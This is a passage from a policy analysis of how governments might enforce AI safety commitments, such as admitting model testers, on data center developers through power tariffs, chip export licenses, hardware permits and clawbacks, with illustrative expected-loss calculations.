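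Developers' deposits also lose their value as a penalty at the wrong time, because the utility may have none left to claim once the data center is fully running. A developer may have to put up security for each megawatt it requests, but it gets the money back as it meets its power-use targets and keeps operating.

The commission has more discretion when a new data center connects directly to an existing power plant. It can approve the arrangement, reject it or impose conditions needed for reliability. If it misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. At least every five years, the commission must review any conditions without an end date, but only to decide whether to extend or rescind them. In July 2026 it allowed an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that the data center can cut its demand rapidly in an emergency, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location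 next to wind farm* (Wilden 2026).

The general connection standards took longer. Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes a March 2026 draft with substantial financial and disclosure obligations. In September, the commission adopted a softer version that dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Texas relaxed its proposed terms while developers were queuing to connect, so a shortage of connections does not by itself make a government impose strict terms.

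### The federal rules in late 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while states regulate sales to final customers such as data centers. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. Its order to the grid operator PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), would define large customers as new customers that need at least 50 megawatts and connect to high-voltage lines.

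White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* summarizes what FERC wants. Large customers, or the utilities buying transmission for them, would make minimum payments backed by collateral. Customers willing to reduce their power use could get new kinds of service, including a temporary one while the grid operator finishes upgrades. Data centers would also pay for equipment that reports their power use in real time and lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely. However, the orders do not make a developer's refusal of a model test grounds for disconnection.

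The rules for connecting large customers to the grid are not yet settled. The grid operators filed their proposals with FERC on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the filings as sweeping, but FERC still has to decide on them. FERC had not formally proposed a separate national rule when its *Docket No. RM26-4-000* was last updated in July.

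FERC's earlier decisions suggest that it would be wary of a safety condition. In March it denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which wanted a ruling that PJM could refuse large customers it could not serve reliably (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*). In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation, finding that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). That plan concerned a shortage of electricity, which is much closer to FERC's work than the behavior of AI models is.

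FERC also said that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. Developers that signed early may therefore keep their older terms.

### What utilities and regulators may demand

Utilities in most states have a duty to serve. In return for a protected territory, a utility must supply any customer there that pays and follows reasonable rules. It can usually disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills, tampering or danger to the system. A developer that pays its bills but refuses a model test gives the utility no such reason. The duty also weakens leverage from contract renewal, because the utility can't threaten to stop serving the data center when the contract expires.

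Utilities must also avoid undue discrimination, the practice of treating similar customers differently without a good reason. AEP Ohio can charge data centers on special terms because their size creates unusual costs and risks for the grid. Two data centers with the same electrical needs create the same costs even if only one admits government testers, so a utility would need another reason to charge them different prices.

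Regulators' mandates are the third obstacle. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups asked FERC's predecessor to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that a duty to act in the "public interest" did not authorize the commission to pursue the public good in general. The commission could consider discrimination only as far as it affected matters within its authority, such as the costs customers paid.

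By the same reasoning, an energy regulator could probably require a data center to protect its power controls from hackers, since a sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand can destabilize a grid. Some of those precautions would also help protect model weights. Testing whether a model can help someone write malicious software is much further from the regulator's authority.

A state legislature could widen its utility commission's mandate and make compliance with certain AI safety rules a condition of large-customer service. The commission could then revise the tariff as the rules changed. Tariffs suit this better than leases because regulators can change them for all customers while contracts are running. But the bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would override state laws on frontier AI safety might also override such a condition.

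Congress could write conditions for data centers on federal land. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes keeping these projects subject to state utility rules. It also proposes that projects receiving federal support report regularly on their energy use and ownership, and lose their permit or operating license if they fail to. The reports would make breaches easier to detect, but revoking a permit or license has the same weakness as ending a lease.

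### When the government sells the power

Federal power agencies sell electricity, so they can bargain over contract terms. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation, supplies local utilities across most of Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states, and sells directly to some large industrial customers. Section 10 of the TVA Act allows contracts of up to 20 years and lets TVA's board include terms it considers necessary or desirable for the act's purposes. The board can cancel a contract if the buyer breaks those terms.

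The purposes of the TVA Act include national defense, so TVA has a better argument than an ordinary utility for requiring a developer to guard its model weights. The same argument might support a testing requirement. No court has decided whether the act allows either requirement.

Many data centers in the region buy from a local utility, so TVA would need a flow-down clause in its contract with that utility. xAI, for example, requested 150 megawatts for its Memphis data center through Memphis Light, Gas and Water. Because the request exceeded 100 megawatts, TVA's board also had to approve it, which it did in November 2024. The board could have asked for safety commitments then, but to enforce them after approval, it would have needed a contract term that remained in force.

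Public ownership also limits how quickly a seller can cut off a customer. In a 1978 case about the same Memphis utility, the Supreme Court held that if state law allows disconnection only for good cause, a public utility must give customers notice and a chance to object before disconnecting them. TVA's priorities can also change with the administration, because the president appoints its board and can remove members, as happened to several in 2025.

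The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells power from federal dams in the Pacific Northwest, has less room to impose conditions. Federal law requires it to meet the needs of public utilities and cooperatives that request power, and they serve most of the data centers. A utility that adds a single customer needing ten average megawatts or more within a year generally can't buy Bonneville's cheapest power for that customer. This lets Bonneville treat large new customers differently, but Congress chose the grounds. Bonneville's next long-term contracts, signed in 2025, run until 2044, and adding a safety term before then would probably require the utilities' consent or a new law.

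### Cutoffs, curtailment and higher prices

At IFP's early-2025 prices, a data center with 100,000 chips that went without power for a year would waste $1.125 billion of capital and save $55 million on electricity, a net loss of about $1.07 billion. The table compares three year-long penalties, again assuming that complying with the safety obligation costs $200 million a year and that the government detects half of all breaches.

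| Penalty | Developer's loss | Expected loss if the government always acts on detected breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Full cutoff | $1.07 billion | $535 million |
| One-fifth less power | $214 million | $107 million |
| Double the price | $55 million | $28 million |

Only the full cutoff can make the developer comply, and only if the government acts on at least 37% of detected breaches. A partial curtailment would have to remove well over a third of the data center's power to work, even if the government acted on every breach it detected. The developer could also stop its least valuable work first, so losing one-fifth of its power may cost it less than the table suggests.

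Low priority for power during shortages would matter even less. If it meant an extra 100 hours without power each year, the developer would lose about $12 million. That may be why developers will accept interruptible service in exchange for an earlier connection.

A higher electricity price would keep the data center open and bring in money, like the tax on Vernon's mine. But to make the developer comply, the surcharge would have to be about 65 cents per kilowatt-hour, on top of a normal price of 9 cents. A regulator that must base prices on the cost of service could hardly approve it.

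A year without power is also longer than most disputes would last. If the developer complied after a month and the utility immediately restored power, the developer would lose only about $89 million. It might therefore break the promise until someone caught it, and only then comply. A cutoff with a fixed minimum length would discourage the first breach more, but officials would find it harder to justify after the developer had complied. If the developer rents its chips, the loss may also fall on their owner, depending on the rental contract.

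When power is scarce, a threat to cut off a data center is somewhat more credible, because the utility can sell the power to other waiting customers if its lines can carry it to them. The utility then has less reason to fear losing revenue, although local officials may still want to protect the jobs and taxes.

### Data centers with their own power plants

A developer can weaken this lever by building a power plant next to the data center. If the plant supplies four-fifths of the electricity, cutting the grid connection removes only a fifth, and the developer's expected loss falls to at most $107 million. If the plant supplies all of it, the utility has little left to withhold.

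Developers that build their own power plants mostly do so to save time. xAI ran portable gas turbines in Memphis while it waited for more power from the grid. The data center planned at the Savannah River Site would also generate its own power. Texas reviews data centers that share a site with a power plant only if the plant already exists, so a developer that builds a new plant with its data center also avoids that review.

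Most power plants still need backup when they break down or close for maintenance. Those with no grid connection need spare generators or batteries. According to White & Case, even data centers that seldom draw power from the grid benefit from its stability, so FERC wants data centers beside power plants to pay for some grid services based on their full demand.

On-site generation also creates new dependencies. A gas plant needs fuel, usually from a pipeline, and a large one needs a federal air-pollution permit that it must renew every five years. Pipeline regulators and environmental agencies therefore have continuing power over the data center, but they have no more authority over AI models than electricity regulators do.

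### Paducah and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Energy Department is providing land for a data center campus at Paducah, but the campus will buy its electricity from Jackson Purchase Energy, a cooperative. Big Rivers Electric, a larger cooperative, will provide wholesale service. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) says that NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage for the 1.8-gigawatt campus.

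The gas plant will connect to the grid, so the campus will still depend on the two cooperatives. That could give them leverage, but Jackson Purchase would have much to lose from cutting off the campus, which would probably use more power than all the cooperative's other customers combined. In July 2026 the power agreement still needed approval from the Kentucky Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities' rates and service. The Energy Department could ask the cooperatives to treat a breach of the lease as a breach of the power agreement too, but the commission would have to accept a term unrelated to rates or service.

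The department says that, consistent with the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the project's new generation and storage will exceed the campus's needs and supply the surplus to the region. An earlier draft compact asked developers to pay for all the generation and transmission their data centers required, and to sign long-term contracts so that households would not bear the cost of abandoned projects. PYMNTS's *White House Eyes Voluntary Agreement with AI Companies on Data Center Costs* (2026) described the draft compact as voluntary, with no new federal mandate.

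The pledge is also nonbinding, according to *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026). In July the White House expanded it to include NextEra, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase. If a Kentucky household ended up paying for the campus's power lines, it could not sue over the broken pledge, and the White House could apply only political pressure.

The Kentucky commission can make much of the promise enforceable by requiring the same terms in the power agreement. It could require minimum payments, collateral and an exit fee, as Ohio's commission did. The utility would then know from its own accounts whether the customer had paid, and would have a financial reason to collect. A promise to let the government test AI models could go into the same agreement only if the commission had authority over that subject. Even then, neither cooperative would have a financial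 reason to enforce the promise, because neither would lose money if the developer broke it.

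## Chip export licenses and the replacement of hardware

Officials who license chip exports, unlike electricity regulators, are supposed to consider national security. But the United States licenses chips only when they are exported, so the licenses generally give the government no leverage over domestic data centers. A developer that buys Nvidia chips for a data center in Ohio needs no license, whether or not it lets the government test its models.

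The main chip measures of 2026 leave this limit in place. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. The rule, in force since November 19, covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Three chip bills now before Congress also concern foreign sales. The export controls that Commerce placed on Anthropic in June affected a US developer, but they applied to its models, not its chips.

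Many data centers abroad need no chip license either. The November rule formally rescinded a January 2025 rule that was never enforced and would have required licenses almost everywhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need licenses for several groups of restricted countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. They also need them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. In those five countries, companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American developer can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license but needs one in Abu Dhabi.

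### From application to revocation

The exporter, usually a chip company or server maker, applies to BIS and names the chips, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. BIS may refuse it, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as a security standard for the building, a ban on certain customers or regular reports on where the chips are. A license normally lasts four years, though BIS can set a different period.

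The exporter holds the license and must pass its conditions on in writing to the other parties they affect. A developer that rents the chips may be several contracts away from the exporter, so a duty to admit model testers would need a flow-down clause, as it would in a land lease.

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court. BIS therefore risks much less by revoking a license than a landlord agency does by ending a lease, because ending a lease could cost the government billions in damages.

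Revoking an export license stops only the chips that have not yet shipped. If a license covers 100,000 chips and BIS revokes it after 80,000 have arrived, the operator loses the last 20,000 but keeps running the 80,000 it has. BIS can't switch those chips off, and revoking the license gives it no right to collect them.

BIS has other powers over a buyer that broke the conditions. It can fine the buyer up to twice the value of the transaction, or $6 billion on a $3 billion order, though it would struggle to collect from a foreign company with no American assets. It can put the buyer on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to sell it American technology. Companies that know of a violation are also barred from servicing the chips involved, so the operator could lose the manufacturer's support.

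The November rule also restricts how foreign data centers use chips they already have. If a data center begins to supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, its owner or operator needs a new license. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between linked buildings.

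Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily remove installed chips, so it threatens to withhold future ones. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal can be contested, and operators may dispute their obligations for business they took on before November.

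### Status that the government can withdraw

Once an operator has received all the chips under a license, it needs nothing more from BIS until it wants more chips. Validated end-user status, however, gives the operator a continuing benefit. BIS extended this status to data centers in October 2024 in its rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that exporters can ship to an approved data center under one general authorization, without applying for each order, and that the host country must assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure.

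The operator must meet the program's requirements "up front", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That could create the same problem as a construction permit, but the operator must also file reports and accept site reviews to keep its status. The status is harder to grant than to withdraw, because the committee of agencies that runs the program must agree unanimously to approve an operator but can remove one by majority vote.

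The operator also holds the status directly, so the government doesn't have to pursue a breach through the exporter. Losing the status would quickly affect an operator that buys chips every few months, because each order would again need its own license, which could take months. It would have very little effect on an operator that has finished buying.

BIS has withdrawn validated end-user status before, from foreign-owned chip factories in China rather than AI data centers. The status had let the factories import most American equipment without licenses. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) took effect on December 31, 2025. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs in China*, gave the factories 120 days to apply for and obtain licenses. BIS intended to let them keep running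 existing plants but not expand or upgrade them. Samsung and SK Hynix, which had held their permission indefinitely, then received licenses for 2026 only and had to reapply the next year.

A similar penalty would suit a data center that breaks a safety obligation. BIS could allow spare parts for the installed chips but refuse newer chips, so the data center could stay open. But BIS justified the 2025 withdrawal by calling the program a loophole that put American competitors at a disadvantage. The factories lost their status because policy changed, much as the offshore wind developers lost their leases.

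### The approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized exports to two state-linked companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the detailed terms.

The UAE had already accepted broader commitments in May 2025, when it and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It promised to bring its national-security rules closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The first two promises protect chips and models, while the third brings investment to the United States. A company or government that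 falls short on security but invests generously may therefore still keep its licenses.

Export law generally keeps license files confidential, so outsiders depend on what the department and the companies choose to announce about compliance. Outsiders cannot tell whether G42 or Humain has met every condition, or whether officials have quietly waived some.

The small size of the approvals gave Washington more leverage over the buyers. Press reports in May 2025 described a plan for the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. At that rate, an approval for 35,000 chips would supply G42 for about four months, and it would soon need another. Like one phase of a phased lease, the license left most of what the buyer wanted to later approvals.

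American companies are also due to run much of the Abu Dhabi campus. In Richardson and colleagues' data on projects outside the United States, American companies operated 27% of the projects reported to involve AI by number and 56% by investment value. Washington can give such operators orders about chips that have already arrived, a power it does not get from revoking a license.

### Why chips restore leverage

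A developer can use the same land for decades, but it will want new chips after about four years. If exporting those chips to the data center's country requires a license, the developer or its operator must then apply to BIS again.

The licensor has leverage even at the first delivery, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*). By then the owner has paid for the building and the power supply, which are worth little without chips. The agency that leased the land, by contrast, has already given away most of what the developer wanted.

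Delaying a license can also penalize a developer. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model of a 100-megawatt American data center, opening three months late costs about $178 million and opening a year late costs about $550 million. If a foreign site lost similar amounts, BIS could seriously harm the developer by processing a license application slowly. BIS can do this without proving a breach, but the delay would deter breaches only if the developer knew the reason for it.

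The United States also has less reason than a host government to spare the data center. American counties don't lose tax revenue if a data center in Abu Dhabi goes without new chips, and while demand for chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell them to another buyer if the government refuses a license. In the enforcement condition, the chance that the US government acts therefore need not fall after construction, whereas the chance that a landlord acts may. If chips became plentiful, Nvidia would lose a sale with each refusal and have more reason to lobby against refusals.

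### One facility over twelve years

Suppose a foreign data center with 100,000 chips runs for twelve years, the lifetime Phillips-Robins and colleagues used in their model. The owner replaces all the chips every four years.

| Year | What the owner needs from BIS | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First chips, for a finished building | High |
| 1–3 | Nothing until the next generation | Depends on the owner's plans for year 4 |
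| 4 | Second set | High again |
| 5–7 | Nothing until the next generation | Depends on the owner's plans for year 8 |
| 8 | Third and last set | High for the last time |
| 9–12 | Nothing | Little or none |

The developer that uses the site has agreed to let government staff test its models, which costs it $200 million a year. If BIS refused the chips due in year 4, the developer would have to make do with the old ones, at an illustrative cost of $3 billion over the next four years. The government has an even chance of detecting a breach in any year, so over four years the chance of detecting it at least once is:

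1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

If BIS refuses the new chips after 40% of detected breaches, the expected loss is:

0.94 × 0.4 × $3 billion ≈ $1.1 billion

Complying for four years costs $800 million, so the developer complies. These figures don't account for interest. Breaking its promise would save the developer the $800 million before it lost the chips, so a developer that badly needs cash might break it anyway.

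Once the last set of chips has arrived in year 8, the developer has nothing more to lose at this site and stops complying. It would still have a reason to comply if it needed licenses for other sites or might refit the building in year 12.

When chips last longer, operators replace them less often, so BIS has fewer export licenses to decide on. Large cloud companies have depreciated their servers over five or six years, and old chips can still do less demanding work after newer ones take over training frontier models.

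| Chip life | Deliveries after opening | Years left after the last delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Years 3, 6 and 9 | 3 |
| 4 years | Years 4 and 8 | 4 |
| 6 years | Year 6 | 6 |

With six-year chips, BIS makes one decision after the opening and has no further leverage for the second half of the facility's life.

Large operators may also buy in stages. If the owner in this example replaced a quarter of its chips each year, it would need BIS's approval every year, but each refusal would cost it less. Losing one batch would cost $750 million. With a 50% chance of detection and a 40% chance of refusal, the expected loss from a year's breach would be $150 million, which is less than the cost of complying. BIS would have to refuse at least two batches to deter a breach.

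Rival suppliers weaken the threat more. Buying from another American designer, such as AMD, doesn't help the developer, because the same licenses apply. American export law also covers many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept that provision's worldwide scope. The developer would need a supplier willing and able to ignore American law, most likely a Chinese one such as Huawei. If Huawei's chips could offset two-thirds of the $3 billion loss, the expected penalty would fall to about $375 million and the developer would break its promise. With these figures, the threat fails once a rival can offset about 29% of the loss.

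Smuggling is another way around a refusal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A developer would struggle to hide 100,000 smuggled chips in a large data center, but might be able to hide a smaller order. It could also rent computing in a country where the operator needs no license.

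### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills before Congress, is meant to make smuggling easier to detect. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several ways to comply, including inventories at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than a millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away.

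Location verification works on current hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not always whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore, and it could not show that a chip had moved to another building in the same city.

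The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

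Nvidia then adopted a version of the idea. On November 30 it announced that companies outside the United States that buy its chips and rent out the computing power, known as "neoclouds", would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect. It is also creating the post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

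Nvidia can enforce such terms by deciding who gets scarce chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates any chips, and can take chips back if a data center runs late. Unlike BIS, Nvidia could in principle also refuse chips to a data center in Ohio. But it has little commercial reason to turn away a good customer for refusing a model test.

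The bill had not become law by early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examined the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets the department choose the kind. Rehman objected that inspections need only be "periodic", so an operator warned of a visit could move incriminating equipment first. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers for information on illegal exports. Insiders can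 report things that a location ping would not reveal, such as a hidden customer. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the whistleblower bill had passed the Senate.

Tracking raises the chance of detecting a diverted chip but does little to enforce duties about AI models, because a chip's location doesn't show which model it is training or whether the developer has shown that model to government testers.

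### Chips that need a renewed permit

Hardware licensing would give the government some control over chips even after it has allowed a buyer to have them. Each chip would contain a small security processor with its own identity number and a tamper-resistant counter. The operator would need a digital permit to keep the chip running at full speed. Each permit would cover one chip for a set period, perhaps 90 days, or for a set amount of computation. The licensor would sign the permit with a secret key, and the security processor would check the signature. If the permit ran out, the chip would slow down or stop. The operator could load permits by hand, so the chips would not need an internet connection.

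A government could enforce safety obligations by refusing to renew permits until the chips went out of use, including in years 9 to 12 of the example. It would not have to close the building or persuade a utility to cut the power. If Congress required permits for domestic chips as well, it could do the same in Ohio.

Still, the refusal would have to last to work. As with a power cutoff, a year's stoppage could make the developer comply, but a single 90-day period would do it too little harm.

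*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious design. A "guarantee processor" on the device would produce verifiable claims about what the AI chip had done and enforce rules on what it could do next. A secure enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it. Such a device could directly check whether a developer was meeting some of its duties, whereas a permit can only be used to reward or punish the developer.

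The parts are at different stages of development. Checking a digital signature is routine, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers buy a license to unlock. Existing chips also contain security modules, but Aarne and Petrie warn that companies designed them to resist weaker attackers, and did so under pressure to release products quickly. The enclosure is the least mature part, because methods for proving that hardware resists tampering are less developed than those for software. No leading AI chip is publicly known to require a periodic government permit.

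Chips already in use would lack the mechanism. If manufacturers began to include it and operators replaced a quarter of their chips a year, half of a fleet of fixed size would still lack it after two years. Operators that disliked the permits could also stockpile older chips before the new ones arrived.

Security experts worry that whoever stole the signing key, or found a flaw in the processor, could shut down data centers around the world. A manufacturer or spy agency might also plant a weakness on purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in 1,000 and an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be:

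1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But an attacker may need to alter only one device to steal a powerful model from it, and the same test would catch that device 0.1% of the time.

Foreign buyers have a further reason for distrust. A country that had spent billions on American chips would need American permits to use them, and Washington could demand new concessions at every renewal. Vernon's mining companies feared the same kind of hold-up over their mines. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one bloc could exploit flaws in an operating license to restrict another bloc's chips. One answer is to give each device two security processors, made by rival blocs, that must agree. In their illustration, this raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

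The chip industry expects such features to reduce its sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The association was objecting to location checks, but its argument applies more strongly to permits, which, unlike location checks, can stop a data center. Any buyers who switched to Chinese chips would also be beyond the reach of American export licenses, so a permit system that drove away enough of them would reduce the leverage it was meant to increase.

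Congress has so far sided with the industry on kill switches. Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a provision that the bill does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch". A government that wanted to require permits would need a separate law, and would probably have to limit its own power to refuse them. It could list the breaches that justify a refusal, let chips keep running at reduced speed, and require a second country's approval before any permit lapsed. Each limit would reassure buyers, but if the second country hosted the data center, it might use its veto to protect the data center.

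## Clawbacks, performance bonds and staged payments

A financial penalty, unlike a power cutoff, leaves the data center running. Whether officials can collect it depends largely on who holds the money when the developer breaks its promise.

### Who holds the money

A clawback is a right to recover a benefit already paid if the recipient breaks its conditions. With a performance bond, the developer puts up money or a guarantee in advance, usually through a bank or insurer, and forfeits it if it breaks the conditions. With staged payments, the government pays each installment only after the developer has met a condition. Agreed damages are a sum, set by a formula in the contract, that the developer owes for a particular breach, so the government doesn't have to prove what the breach cost it.

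| Device | Who holds the money at the time of a breach | What the government has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clawback | The developer | Demand repayment, and sue if the developer refuses |
| Performance bond | A bank, insurer or other third party | Make a claim under the bond |
| Staged payment | The government | Keep the money |
| Agreed damages | The developer | Send a bill, and sue if the developer doesn't pay |

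Suppose a developer has promised to admit model testers in return for $600 million in cash. Complying costs $200 million a year and the agency detects half of all breaches, as in the earlier examples. If the agency has already paid, an official has to decide to sue a large employer, and the case may last for years. Say the agency sues after 20% of detected breaches and recovers 70% of the money on average. The expected loss from a breach is:

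0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × $600 million = $42 million

If the agency still had the money, it might refuse to pay after 70% of detected breaches:

0.5 × 0.7 × $600 million = $210 million

The developer complies only if the agency still has the money. If the agency withheld payment, the developer would have to sue to get it and would go without the money in the meantime.

Recipients have good reason to dislike this arrangement, because a government can also withhold money from a company that has done nothing wrong. The Commerce Department canceled semiconductor research awards worth about $7.8 billion as its priorities changed, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. It had spent only $64.1 million on one canceled award. A developer that has seen this will value a future payment at less than its face value, and may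 ask for more money or earlier payment.

### Project companies with nothing to recover

Investors often put each data center into its own company, so that a failure there doesn't spread to the rest of the business. Suppose such a company owns a data center that cost $5 billion and owes its lenders $4 billion. If it fails and the building and used chips sell for $3.5 billion, the lenders will normally have first claim and take everything, leaving nothing for a government with a $600 million clawback.

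The usual answer is a parent guarantee, in which the parent company promises to pay what the project company owes. Wisconsin obtained one from the electronics manufacturer Foxconn in 2017. According to the state's economic development agency (WEDC, 2017), Foxconn's parent, Hon Hai, would be responsible for 75% of any clawback. Foxconn's chairman, Terry Gou, personally guaranteed the other 25%, so he would have owed $125 million on a $500 million clawback.

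A parent guarantee is less useful if the parent is likely to fail at the same time as the project. A slump in demand for AI could ruin both a data center and the developer behind it, while a bank that had issued a bond would probably still be able to pay. The guarantee may also penalize the wrong company. If an investment firm leases the land and its tenant refuses a model test, the investment firm has to pay, and it would need a term in the tenant's contract to recover the money.

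AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes a broader rule, in which Congress would apply subsidy limits and penalties to the parent company across all its subsidiaries and joint ventures. Agencies would then not have to negotiate a guarantee for each project.

### The CHIPS Act and Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section sets out when the Commerce Department must take the money back. If a project misses its target dates for starting or finishing, the department must progressively recover up to the full award. It must recover the full award if the company breaks a ten-year agreement not to substantially expand its chipmaking in China or certain other countries, or if the company knowingly shares research or technology with a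 "foreign entity of concern" after Commerce has warned that the technology raises national-security concerns.

The limits on sharing technology and expanding abroad are a useful precedent for safety obligations because they govern what a company does after its factory opens. Under the limit on expansion, the company must report a planned deal, and Commerce has 90 days to decide whether the deal would break the agreement. If so, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the deal.

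Congress wrote that Commerce "shall" recover the money, which makes it harder for officials to avoid a confrontation. Commerce's own rule on sharing technology is less strict, providing that a breach "may result in recovery of up to the full amount", as quoted by the AI Now Institute.

Commerce also pays CHIPS awards in stages. If a company misses the "due date" for a milestone, Commerce withholds the payment for that milestone. If the company hasn't finished the whole project by a separate "clawback date", Commerce may demand back money it has already paid. By April 2026, no company that GAO examined had missed a due date, so Commerce's willingness to withhold a payment was untested. Excluding Intel, Commerce had paid only about 22% of the direct funding it had awarded.

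Intel's award began in the same way. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the securities regulator, describes funding of up to $7.865 billion for factories and workforce programs in four states. Commerce would reimburse Intel as it reached milestones such as completing buildings, producing wafers and winning outside customers. For serious breaches, Commerce could withhold payments or require repayment. It would also receive a share of unusually high profits.

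Commerce had paid Intel $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the government changed the deal. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, Commerce would pay the remaining $5.7 billion sooner in exchange for Intel shares. Another $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips. These two sums bought the government a 9.9% stake. Intel announced that the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion would end "to create permanency of capital".

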